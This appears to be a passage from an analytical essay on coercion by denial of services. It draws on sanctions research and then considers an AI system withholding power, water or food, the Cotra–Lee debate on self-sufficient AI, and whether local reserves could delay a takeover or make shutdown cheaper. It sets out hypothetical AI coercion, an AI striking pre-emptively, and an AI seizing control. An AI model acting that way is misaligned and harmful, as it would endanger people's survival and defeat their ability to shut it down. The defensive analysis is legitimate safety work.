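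Greater economic damage doesn't reliably make sanctions succeed. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that researchers may overestimate the damage by ignoring new trade with other countries, and that success depends on how the damage compares with what the target would have to give up. Sanctions over human rights succeed more often than those meant to change a regime or settle a territorial dispute. A town might give up inspections fairly soon but resist for years if the operator wanted to govern it. Kranz's bargaining model includes other influences on the size of the concession, such as shortages that voters notice, reliable supply from third countries and a norm against yielding.

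Most denials are much shorter than the famous ones. Sanctions imposed in the 2010s that have since ended lasted 2.7 years on average, compared with more than 13 years for those imposed in the 1950s. The recent average is misleadingly low because it leaves out sanctions still in force. Of the sanctions imposed in the 1950s, 5.4 per cent are still in force.

These figures are an uncertain guide to a complete denial of water or power. Since 2003, fewer than one pair of countries in a thousand has been under a complete trade sanction at any time, and most sanctions don't restrict trade. The few complete ones have worked better than partial ones. The people who decide whether to comply may also suffer less than everyone else. One study in the review found that targets are more likely to comply if they are more democratic and more equal. If the mayor's house has solar panels and the flats have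 none, the town's ability to hold out may mostly prolong suffering in the flats. A reserve that keeps everyone above the survival minimum avoids much of this problem.

### States and AI systems as coercers

Nearly all this evidence concerns states. An AI system that withheld services for its own ends would face different losses, which would depend heavily on whether it still needed people.

| | State | AI that needs people | AI that needs nobody |
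|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Elections and allies may end the denial, but some last for decades | Its developers may replace it or shut it down first | It can wait as long as it can protect and repair itself |
| Cost of keeping up the denial | Lost trade and damaged alliances | Harm to workers and firms that maintain it | Little, unless people fight back |
| Finding hidden inputs | Customs records and spies | Orders, repair logs and messages in the systems it runs | The same, perhaps with robots to inspect sites |
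| Human labour | Officials, police and technicians, who may refuse | Workers in power, mining, chipmaking and repair | None |

An AI may be less patient than a state. If it expects its developers to replace it within months, it may have to act quickly, while a government can leave an embargo in place for decades out of habit. A state can also make a promise of restraint more believable by joining institutions whose rules constrain it. Nobody knows how an AI could do the same, so a council would have less reason to expect that giving in to an AI would end the coercion.

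The AI's clearest advantage is finding hidden inputs. A customs office might take months to learn which part a workshop lacks, but an AI that runs the town's ordering, deliveries and repair records could check every machine at once. It would know much less about spare parts bought with cash, or about what a retired operator remembers.

An AI that needs people has hidden inputs of its own. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, notes that single suppliers dominate some stages of chipmaking, including lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. It also cites the argument that computing power is unusually easy for governments to control because they can detect it, measure it and keep others from using it. People could therefore deny the AI chips or computing power in return, although the few firms and governments that could do this may be thousands of kilometres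 from the town.

### When AI no longer needs people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has proposed the *self-sufficient AI population* as a milestone for this independence. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would handle every step of production and maintenance itself, from mining quartz for silicon to repairing power lines. This requires both sufficiently capable AI and robots that someone has already built and put to work. At the start of 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

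The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years. One reason he expects a long wait is that today's humanoid robots have clumsy hands and break down too often. Cotra thinks the robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that AI progress will supply better brains.

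The time needed to build a robot workforce depends heavily on how long each robot lasts. Cotra puts present production at roughly 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If that doubled every year and the robots never wore out, there would be ten million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million, so the two disagree mostly about whether that period has begun. If each robot lasted only a week, however, keeping ten million at work would take 520 million new ones a year, which production would not reach until year 17.

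Lee also doubts that AI systems would have all the knowledge they need. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could recover the rest by experiment. The makers of Fogbank had records and a pilot plant and still struggled, which supports Lee's view, but they could not run thousands of experiments at once.

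The number of people AI still needs matters more for coercion than when it will become fully independent. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. An AI that cut off their food and power would be starving its own workforce. These people could also refuse to work, and a reserve of food would help them hold out. Lee expects that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it became fully self-sufficient, but hopes that people would not put up with it.

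If the AI needed only a thousand people, it could feed, guard and reward them at one site, and nobody else would gain leverage by refusing to work. Cotra therefore warns that a few coerced people or willing defectors would become very important once the AI needed only hundreds or thousands of workers. An AI could also take over the world and stay in control while it still depended on people for physical work. Once it needed nobody, it might take what it wanted instead of asking for it.

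### The objection from superior force

The most serious objection to relying on reserves is that an AI able to deny every service could probably destroy the reserves too. To keep the power off against governments and armies, it would need to control networks, machines and perhaps weapons, which it could also use to burn crops and wreck workshops. A much weaker AI could not keep up the denial, because people would shut it down or repair the service. On this view, reserves matter only in a middle range of power, where the AI can withhold services but can't destroy the alternatives. A rapidly improving AI might pass through that range in weeks.

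One reply is that reserves raise the power an AI needs for a takeover. An AI can force people without reserves to comply as soon as it can keep services off, but if they have reserves, it also has to find and destroy thousands of farms, wells and workshops. Suppose that takes eight times as much power. Reserves would then delay the takeover by three years if the AI's power doubles every year, or by nine months if it doubles every three months. The AI would also have to attack openly, which would warn people who hadn't noticed the danger. If it still needed workers, it couldn't safely destroy the farms that fed them.

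An AI that saw people building reserves might strike before they finished, and so bring the conflict forward. Ordinary farms and repair shops would provoke it less than a programme governments announced as a defence against AI.

A second reply is that, even if a sufficiently powerful AI could destroy everything, reserves lower the cost of switching systems off before they have that power. Suppose an AI has a probability p of causing €500 million in damage, and switching it off would prevent this. If the shutdown costs the town €50 million in lost services, it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 10 per cent. If reserves reduce that cost to €10 million, it is worthwhile when p exceeds 2 per cent. The council could then act on weaker evidence and recover more easily from a false alarm. The reserves don't have to survive an attack to provide this benefit, but people must still be able and willing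 to switch the system off.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone predicting extinction or permanent disempowerment must explain separately why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, since evidence for one failure does not establish the others. Anyone who thinks reserves are useless would have to show that the AI would gain the power to deny services and the power to destroy scattered reserves at almost the same time, that it could find those reserves, and that it would no longer need the people they support.

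Defenders of reserves would have to show that the gap between those powers is long enough to use, and that the reserves would keep people above the survival minimum without inputs the AI controls. For the second reply, they would need evidence that governments would switch systems off sooner if doing so caused less harm. Researchers could start testing some of this now. Cotra wants a detailed map of how many people AI production needs, updated as automation spreads. A town that disconnected its waterworks for a week to look for hidden inputs could also record the harm the shutdown caused.
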